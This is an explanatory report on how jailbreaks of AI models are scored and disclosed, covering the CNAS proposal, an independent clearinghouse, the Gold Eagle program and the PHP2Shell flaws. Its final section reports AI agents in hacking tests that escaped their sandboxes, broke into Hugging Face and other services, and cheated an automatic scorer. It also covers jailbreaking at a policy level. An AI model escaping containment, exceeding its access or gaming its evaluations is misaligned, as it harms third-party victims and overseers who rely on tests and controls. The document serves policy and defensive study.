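A different baseline could change the Amazon result. Anthropic compared what the models could produce, but SecurityBrief UK reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs. An official could accept that Haiku was able to write the same exploit but still ask whether, for example, Haiku needed fifty attempts and Fable 5 needed one.

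It is also unclear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as "widely available". In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If a $300 jailbreak of Grok counts as an existing tool, then a Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities scores zero. That score correctly measures what one more jailbreak adds, but the rule is worrying for the industry as a whole, because the developer with the weakest safeguards would lower the scores of everyone else's jailbreaks, and each company could cite the others as a reason not to hurry.

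The grader's interests can also affect the rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers have a standing reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that a finding one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. A competitor that reports a jailbreak has an incentive to overstate its severity, and an official who has already restricted a model would also have reason to favor a high score. A published rubric helps with this problem only if someone outside the dispute applies it.

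### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive flaw reports from outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the programme's terms unusually open. Submissions are unpaid, but anyone can make one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected developers and publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

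Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons does pay, but is much more restrictive. Anthropic must accept the researcher, who must sign an agreement not to reveal any jailbreak, even a fixed one, without Anthropic's express consent. OpenAI's equivalent programme has similar terms. A researcher with a nerve agent jailbreak that works on both companies' models may not know whether telling one company prevents them from telling the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic had just lost its best model for more than two weeks over a cyber jailbreak and badly needed a credible way to handle the next one.

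They found no comparable route at other leading developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. A user can click "thumbs down" on an answer but can't explain the method and gets no acknowledgement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a massively destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, though it closely resembles Kuszmar's with OpenAI a year earlier. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the explanation, because a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew.

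### The CNAS proposal

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA jointly run a standing process for jailbreaks. They would also meet model developers every month to keep track of whether attackers or defenders had the upper hand. For each report, the process would go as follows:

1. Take in the report.
2. Reproduce the jailbreak and try variations of it.
3. Test it on models from across the industry.
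4. Assess how serious it is.
5. Coordinate the sharing of information within the government.
6. Authorise public disclosure in a way that keeps the security risk low.

In June, Anthropic did the third step itself, after the order. Under the CNAS plan, government testers would have done that step first, and Commerce would have had their comparison before making a decision.

CNAS also proposed four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's.

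| Question | CNAS | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak give an attacker? | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Universality | Breadth |
| Does it last through long conversations and tasks that a model carries out on its own? | Depth | No separate axis |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization |
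| How easily could others get it? | Diffusion | Discoverability |

Depth is a useful addition because a real cyberattack usually takes many steps, which makes a jailbreak that works on long tasks much more worrying than one that works for a single exchange. The UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for a single exchange, but days to extend the jailbreak to long tasks that the model carries out with little supervision. The CNAS axes also cover every subject, including weapons, and a capability that is already available lowers one rating without ending the assessment. But CNAS gives no numbers or way to combine the ratings, so two officials could agree on all four ratings and still disagree about what to do.

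The response would depend on the assessment. The mildest would be for the developer to patch the jailbreak. Stronger measures include repairing the safeguards more broadly, limiting the model to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers would be likely to target. CNAS does not set deadlines or say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown, and officials could still ignore the assessment. Its plan would have given Lutnick better information in June but might not have changed his decision.

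### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse outside both the government and the AI companies to run the process. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities, and grade each jailbreak on a rubric written with the developers' help. Outside specialists would verify dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the report confidential for a limited period while developers prepared a fix. Researchers could then publish under their own names and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

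The authors note that this is close to what CERT/CC has done for software since 1988. In the meantime, they ask each developer to publish its grading rubric, let an independent expert hear appeals, and rewrite its non-disclosure agreements so that researchers can report jailbreaks to governments and other affected companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does much of this kind of testing and could gain work from such a body, but the near-term requests don't depend on FAR.AI.

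Some reporting channels already exist. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Large developers can also warn each other privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including those related to weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement. Outside researchers can't submit jailbreaks through it directly, and it doesn't put any government office in charge.

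### Which body should receive the reports

CISA has the most experience of taking reports from outsiders and getting rival companies to act on them. It sponsors VINCE, and flaws reported through its disclosure programme are exempt from the review in which agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret. But its legal powers concern threats to computer systems, so it is a poor place to report a jailbreak that helps someone make a nerve agent. It has also lost many experienced staff.

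CAISI has the technical skill to rate a jailbreak. It already tests unprotected versions of commercial models, so it could tell how much of a model's ability a jailbreak had unlocked. But it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also issued the June order, and a developer might hesitate to send it a finding that could reach BIS the same day. Even if CAISI rated a jailbreak fairly, the public would not see the result, because the White House has told it to stop publishing its assessments.

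The NSA knows better than any other agency what a skilled attacker could do with a jailbroken model, and it already runs the classified test for covered models. But it also has a use for jailbreaks itself. The process that sometimes forces agencies to disclose software flaws probably doesn't cover jailbreaks, so a researcher could reasonably fear that the NSA would keep a report to itself. Pairing the NSA with CAISI, as CNAS suggests, would help only if CAISI could insist on telling the developer.

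A private clearinghouse could promise people who report jailbreaks that it had no power to punish anyone, and foreign researchers might trust it more than an American agency. But it would depend on funding from the companies whose models it graded, and it could not make them fix anything or see classified evidence of attacks. A small nonprofit might also struggle to protect its collection of working jailbreaks from theft.

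The best arrangement is probably to split the jobs among agencies. CERT/CC could take in reports and warn developers, as it has done before, and CAISI and the NSA could test the serious ones. An agency with the power to restrict a model would then receive a tested finding instead of a phone call. Without rules about which findings to pass on and how quickly, the split would only add delay.

### What Anthropic promised to tell the government

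The most specific commitments so far came from Anthropic when it brought Fable 5 back. Besides early access to its models and their safeguards, Anthropic promised to give the government:

- notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, "quickly", after it has investigated and sorted them;
- the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently;
- its reports on malicious use of its models, before it publishes them.

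It also agreed to join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order called for. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. A new team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

None of this has a deadline in hours or days, so "quickly" could mean an afternoon or a month. By comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and CISA may publish an unfixed software flaw after 45. Anthropic also did not name the office it would notify or define "significant", in words or by a CJS level. If it used its own scale, it could rate a finding like Amazon's as CJS-0 and conclude that it had nothing to report, even though officials treated Amazon's finding as an emergency.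 Anthropic could close most of this gap by promising to notify the government, within a stated time and with the evidence for the rating, of any successful bypass of a covered model's safeguards that rates above a stated level.

### What other companies and agencies have adopted

In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a shared framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. They closely follow Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the leading American developers now have a common starting point. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December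 21, 2026. The framework is too new to settle a dispute like the one in June, and it doesn't give researchers a place to send reports.

The framework belongs to the companies whose models it rates. In response to Anthropic's draft, Resilient Cyber had warned that this would raise the same doubts as letting software vendors score their own flaws. It preferred to give the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP was already drafting an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, and its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, so the preference is not neutral.

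Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to patch first, although the scores do not show whether anyone is attacking a flaw or whether the affected system matters. CISA's June patching directive, BOD 26-04, moved federal agencies to a method that takes such factors into account. A jailbreak score has the same limitation, because neither Anthropic's axes nor the Forum's cover where the model is running. The same technique may do little harm in a shop's customer service chatbot but a great deal in an agent with access to a power company's control systems.

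No federal agency has publicly adopted either scale or opened a channel specifically for jailbreak reports. The government's framework for testing covered models may contain its own scale, but the framework is unpublished. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak can now get it rated on a common scale more easily than in June, but still has to choose whether to report it to the developer's own programme or to CERT/CC.

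## July to October 2026: the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On July 14, 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned to the public, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. The models were finding these flaws faster than people could check them or write patches. The US government still had no office for jailbreak reports.

### What the order required

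Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains, and companies could choose whether to take part. The order gave the clearinghouse several jobs:

- coordinate the scanning of software, so that several teams do not spend their time searching the same code;
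- find flaws and check that they are real;
- decide which repairs are most urgent, and help get the patches to the people who need them.

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, twelve days after the deadline. According to *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department had worked on it with industry, and it had already begun to take in and rank flaws. It relies on "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so it has no new legal powers, and there is no sign of a separate budget. Reporting flaws to Gold Eagle is voluntary, and it cannot require anyone to fix them.

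### Where a report goes in

Sources disagree about how Gold Eagle connects to VINCE. The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes people reporting flaws to VINCE, which then refers them to Gold Eagle. Cybersecurity Dive's launch coverage also described VINCE as the entry point.

CISA's fact sheet of August 14 gives the opposite order, with Gold Eagle first. Gold Eagle takes in reports that people have produced with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). CISA's guidance, as quoted by the law firm Wiley, also tells people making traditional disclosures to "continue to use VINCE". CISA helps run Gold Eagle and is responsible for the disclosure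 programme it feeds, so its account should be authoritative. Reports can reach VINCE directly or through Gold Eagle, which takes the findings that AI produces in bulk.

The confusion is understandable. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, also helped the government build the intake part of the clearinghouse, according to The Record. When Cybersecurity Dive asked about the process in August, institute spokesman Paul Ruggiero called the whole thing VINCE.

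### One flaw, from report to patch

Suppose a software company uses an AI model to examine a free PDF-reading program that hospitals and power companies also use. The model finds that an attacker could use a specially made file to take over the server that opens it. CISA has only outlined the stages that a report of such a flaw goes through.

The company submits the finding to Gold Eagle, where an AI system does the initial sorting. Jay Gazlay, who helps run CISA's vulnerability work, said on October 28 that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. For comparison, one forecast was that the whole CVE catalogue would gain about 70,000 new records in 2026.

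The next step is to check that the flaw is real, because AI models sometimes report bugs that do not exist or cannot do any harm. Gazlay said he needs "to see proof" before telling anyone to act, so a report with a working demonstration should do better than one with only a description. This check may matter less than it would have a year ago. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated" because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

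Then Gold Eagle removes duplicates. Many teams are using the same few models to search the same popular programs, so several are likely to find the PDF flaw within weeks of each other. If five teams each email the program's volunteer maintainers, the maintainers have to work out that five differently worded reports describe the same flaw. Gold Eagle could do that for them and send a single report.

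A report's ranking decides how soon a person looks at it. Ruggiero said automation and AI would prioritise the reports before passing them to CERT/CC. The agencies have not published the criteria for ranking them. Gazlay's advice to agencies on patching suggests that CISA cares about whether an attacker can run commands remotely, whether the affected systems face the internet, and whether anyone has exploited the flaw. On that basis, the PDF flaw would rank fairly high, but a flaw that could only crash an internal tool would not. Gazlay said most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored".

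If the report gets through, it opens a case in VINCE, and the usual disclosure process starts. CERT/CC contacts the maintainers, who may well already know about the flaw because most finders write to them first. Once the maintainers have written a patch, Gold Eagle is supposed to help spread it, and people outside government were most hopeful about this part of the plan. Hospitals often do not know which of their systems contain a particular PDF reader. A federal warning could name the affected products and explain how to protect devices that a hospital cannot update. Speed matters because the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers had a way to use the flaw.

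### Does it accept flaws in AI models?

Gold Eagle will probably accept a flaw in an AI system if the flaw is an ordinary software bug. The SGLang flaws, which let strangers run commands on servers that host language models, would fit Gold Eagle's description as well as the PDF flaw does. Gold Eagle almost certainly isn't the place to report a jailbreak.

The main evidence that the clearinghouse does not cover jailbreaks is the wording of the order. Section 2(d) covers scanning for "software vulnerabilities", checking them and distributing patches, and a jailbreak of a hosted model normally has no patch that users can install. CISA's fact sheet uses the phrase "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", in which AI is the tool that finds the flaw. Anthropic also seems to have understood the clearinghouse this way. When it brought Fable 5 back, it promised to join the clearinghouse and, separately,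 to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. The second promise would probably have been unnecessary if the clearinghouse handled jailbreaks.

Some evidence points the other way. CISA opens a VINCE case when a report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, and it lists AI among the technologies its disclosure programme covers. CERT/CC published notices on jailbreaks in 2025. If an automated system found a jailbreak, the report would also be literally "AI-enabled", and the UK AI Security Institute has built systems that find jailbreaks. No published rule excludes such a report.

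Even so, the screening would work poorly for jailbreaks. Two reports of a software flaw are duplicates if they trace back to the same faulty code, but a jailbreak has no faulty line to compare. The check that a finding is real could also wrongly reject a jailbreak that works only some of the time. Someone who finds a jailbreak is better off going to the developer and filing a report in VINCE directly, as Dave Kuszmar eventually did with "Time Bandit".

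Prompt injection is an intermediate case, because the maker can often fix the product and the flaw can get a CVE number. CISA hasn't explained how Gold Eagle would handle such a report, but the clearinghouse would probably accept it because prompt injection is similar enough to a software flaw.

### Who takes part

The government has not published a list of participating companies. Anthropic is the only leading AI developer known to have promised to take part. Officials confirmed at the launch that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would look for flaws through Gold Eagle, according to Morris in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

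Gazlay said that his team at CISA had used a leading model, which he did not name, on a very widely used piece of technology. With it, he said, the team turned a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands. The example is a good reason to be cautious about ranking flaws, because the first report of this one would probably have been given the lowest priority.

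Some operators of critical infrastructure have joined Gold Eagle. WaterISAC, through which American water utilities exchange security warnings, takes part and passes useful findings to its members, who can also apply to join directly (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). This arrangement is sensible for small utilities that could not sort through the reports themselves.

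Companies had already started several programmes of their own by the time Gold Eagle opened, or did so soon afterwards.

| Programme | Who runs it | Known supporters | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Anthropic has promised to join; WaterISAC takes part | AI-found flaws in important software, especially open-source |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies | Finding and handling flaws in open-source software |
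| Athena | Chainguard | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Coordinating work on flaws in open-source software |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Not stated | Coordinating work on software flaws |

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Akrites and Athena both involve leading AI developers, so a company like Anthropic may have several places to send the same finding. Lorenc expects the organisers to end up with a flowchart showing "who you tell in what order", but none of them has published one. Governor Newsom also announced a California programme on August 10 for the state's own systems and critical infrastructure.

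### Duplication and money

Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing the work well and that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, before the Trump administration cut its staff and froze many of its partnerships. He thinks the government should rebuild those. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at Homeland Security, also could not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse.

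CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements the work of companies and volunteers and does not replace it. That answers the complaint about the private sector better than the complaint about CISA. Gold Eagle adds a way of sorting reports to VINCE, which CISA could have built without a new name or the Treasury in charge. VINCE did need additions, though. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes CISA's view that the rising number of AI-found flaws calls for new tools around the platform.

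The Treasury's role is harder to defend. The department had a reason to care early, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, pointed out that researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and working with CISA, while the Treasury has no such relationships and no history of coordinating vulnerability disclosure.

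Moussouris is more positive about the idea. She thinks a clearinghouse that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". In an article for Luta Security, her company, however, she compared a disclosure programme that cannot process what it takes in to "an organism without a digestive system". She said CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months.

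The government's answer to this is an AI system that sorts the reports, which could save a great deal of time on duplicates and mistakes. It helps less with reports that turn out to be real and serious, because someone still has to contact the maker, settle a date and often argue about it. Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC wrote a patch for SGLang himself, but nobody could do that for thousands of cases. Security practitioners also objected that coordination does not create engineers to write the fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Gold Eagle could reduce that shortage a little by sparing maintainers the bad reports.

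### Who sees the data

A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems may worry about who will read the report. At the launch, the White House did not specify who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's leading role adds to the concern about regulators, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the department.

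Staying out may also carry a risk. Participation is voluntary, but regulators may one day expect banks to take part or at least consider what Gold Eagle sends out, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

The 2015 information-sharing act clearly covers reports of software flaws, so the legal terms for reporting are less vague than critics suggest, as long as Congress renews the act before it expires on December 11. But the act protects only the sharing, so a bank that reported a flaw and left it unfixed could still face questions if somebody later broke in. The government has not published any contract that would give participants further protection. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, wants Congress to add protection for companies that report voluntarily.

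Moussouris also warned that a large collection of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for hackers. An intruder could steal from one place information that would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies. VINCE held sensitive reports before Gold Eagle, but far fewer. The agencies could reduce the risk by deleting details once a patch is out and storing working exploits separately, but they have not described what they do.

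No public figures show how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to fix. At the start, Moussouris had asked the government to record a baseline and publish its successes, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped. At the end of October, Gazlay spoke about the cases the clearinghouse was preparing for, not those it had finished.

### The PHP flaws

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, were a good test of the system in the autumn. The flaws, soon called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Researchers had found them with help from AI models, and news of them got out before the fix was released.

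The cause was an old decision about how PHP handles errors. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and goes straight to cleanup. If it was partway through building a piece of data, the cleanup code treats that data as complete. An attacker who carefully arranges the leftover bytes can make the server run commands. In the other flaw, which was similar, PHP kept information from one request after it should have discarded it.

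A developer working for the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, well before the AI audits, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), which draws on the foundation's own review. Nobody had found a way to attack it, and each proposed repair risked breaking existing programs. The developers could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled.

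On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began an audit of PHP. It reported a working attack on August 11, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another method of attack on August 24, and OpenAI reported another on September 18. Investigators used tools including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, but people still made important decisions. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card said that Calif's researchers chose where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

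The PHP team planned to publish its fix on October 22. On October 20 someone posted the flaws' CVE identifiers on the forum Hacker News, with a wrong severity score, and the team moved the release to October 21. Then Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. Chainguard, which had received the fix early to prepare, released corrected software before the official announcement, which let attackers compare the old and new versions and work out what had changed.

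Lorenc defended his company's decision by pointing to reports that attacks had already begun. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) replies that those reports do not hold up and that releasing early was a mistake. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had seen thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and millions later, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. But attempts do not show that anyone broke in, and the leaks themselves may have prompted many of the early ones. Chainguard also runs Athena, which is uncomfortable because a clearinghouse depends on its members keeping secrets until the agreed date.

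### What CISA did, and when

CISA knew about the flaws before the public did. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI and its partners had contacted CISA, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's Super Intelligence Force as part of two months of preparation. The date of the first contact is not public.

After the leak, the European Union's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for the patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. CISA issued its warning on October 21, the day the fixes came out. The NSA and the FBI also issued warnings that day, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*.

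CISA and the NSA told organisations to list every system that uses PHP, patch immediately, and take offline any system they could not patch. CISA had not yet seen a successful attack, but the NSA thought attackers were likely to develop one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. The advice was useful because PHP is often built into products whose owners do not know it is there. It was also hard to follow, because 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received normal updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Unusually, the PHP team issued limited fixes for several of those versions.

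On October 26 CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies until October 29 to fix them. Agencies also had to check whether anyone had already got in, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. This was the first binding step, five days after the patch. CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, which may explain the wait. Three days before the listing, the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts.

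The damage was small compared with the alarm. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, and London's Metropolitan Police took its site offline. About three weeks after the patch, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Mass attacks were difficult because an attacker had to adapt the attack to the exact version of PHP and the software around it. Some experts concluded that the threat had been overblown. They may be right, but the small number of break-ins does not show that the agencies overreacted, because millions of servers might have stayed vulnerable for much longer without the warnings.

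### Whether Gold Eagle helped

Gold Eagle does not appear in OpenAI's account of the government bodies it contacted, or in news reports of the advice from CISA and the NSA. There is no public evidence that the PHP flaws went through it. This is partly because Calif reported its attack three days before CISA published the fact sheet on how the clearinghouse worked. The finders also had little reason to use it, since they knew who maintained PHP and could write to them directly, as Lorenc had predicted most people would.

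Gold Eagle could still have helped with the PHP Foundation's workload. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. From July on, its security team published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or described problems it could not reproduce. Gold Eagle is supposed to remove such reports.

A clearinghouse would have done much less about the two-year delay, because the developers already knew about the problem but could not agree on a repair. It could not have chosen one for a project it did not run. The foundation called this a "structural failure" of decision-making and resources, and is changing its rules so that developers can settle such questions by majority vote. A federal warning that the flaw was dangerous might have pushed the developers to decide sooner, but in 2024 nobody had shown that it was.

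Gold Eagle might even have made the leak more likely. Linux distributors and other companies received the PHP fix early so that they could protect their users on the same day, and one of those companies broke the agreed date. A clearinghouse that shares unpatched flaws with federal agencies, banks and water utilities would give many more people the chance to do the same. It could limit this risk by telling operators only which program is affected and when to have staff ready, and giving the technical details only to the companies that have to prepare the fix.

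## July to December 2026: AI models that entered real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that an AI model under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. The developers were mostly measuring how well their models could hack. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards for these tests and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to keep the models off the internet, but the sandboxes failed.

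These incidents had victims, so under the usual division of labour the FBI should have pursued the intruder and CISA should have helped the victims. One victim told the FBI about its case. No company is known to have reported any of the incidents to CISA.

| Event | Who noticed | Who was told, and when | CISA or FBI notified? | What the agencies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Law enforcement and the public by July 16; OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role around July 20 | FBI, by Hugging Face; OpenAI told authorities it did not name | The FBI declined to comment and has announced no investigation |
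| OpenAI models on other websites and services, from May | OpenAI's reviews and outside researchers | Owners of some services in July; dozens of third parties by September 25 | Neither named | No known action |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in its own logs, July 23–24 | Two of the three organisations and the testing partner on July 27; the public on July 30 | Neither named | No known action |
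| An Anthropic model in January | Anthropic, in August | The affected parties, on an unstated date; the public by September 9 | Neither named | No known action |
| An Anthropic model in British government tests | The UK AI Security Institute | Reported on August 4 | Neither named | No known action |
| A Meta model at one company | Unclear | The public by August 7 | Not known | No known action |
| Google models at three companies | Unclear | The public in September | Not known | No known action |

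### The FBI heard before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the part OpenAI's models played in the attack, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives a timeline of OpenAI's actions based on the company's technical report. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. The next day, staff found evidence that the company's own models were responsible, and OpenAI announced this on July 21. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often runs several tests at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

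OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the models had done between July 7 and July 13. The organisations found that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on their own) had exchanged messages through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to cheat on the hacking exam OpenAI had set them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their answers. The evidence that solved the case was in OpenAI's logs, so an investigator looking for a criminal gang or a foreign spy service would not have found the source of the attack.

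Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and safeguards cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran the analysis on its own machines with a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. CISA's job includes helping victims, and arranging this kind of access before an attack would be useful.

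An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities and been open with them about its findings, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Neither the spokesperson nor the company's own announcement, OpenAI (2026), named the authorities. The announcement does describe one report in detail. The models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial program for storing software packages, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the program's maker. OpenAI had an obvious place to report the software flaw, but not the models' behaviour.

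### OpenAI's other cases

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious of many. In late July OpenAI said its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services during the same episode, along with a few accounts during other tests. On September 25 it said it had notified dozens of third parties about unexpected activity, including cases where models had bypassed access controls or slowed a service down. Some of the affected sites belong to governments, because OpenAI's models often use official sources for research. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among them. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) adds an Australian government health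 website.

Federal agencies have to report their security incidents to CISA, so it may well have heard about these cases from the agencies affected, but it has not commented on them publicly. Commerce, one of those agencies, restricted Fable 5 in June over a jailbreak with no confirmed victim, but it isn't known to have used the same power against any model that broke into a real system.

Outsiders found some of the cases first. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as May 13 and used them to send odd files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for a way in, though nothing suggests they succeeded then. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event, and it privately told Hugging Face about the activity he had flagged.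 But it has admitted to some other incidents only after third parties made them public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, but it assumes that someone would have stopped the tests over two hijacked accounts.

### Victims who had not noticed

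OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents. On July 27 it told the two affected organisations it could reach. Anthropic reports that neither had noticed the intrusion, and that it was still trying to contact the third.

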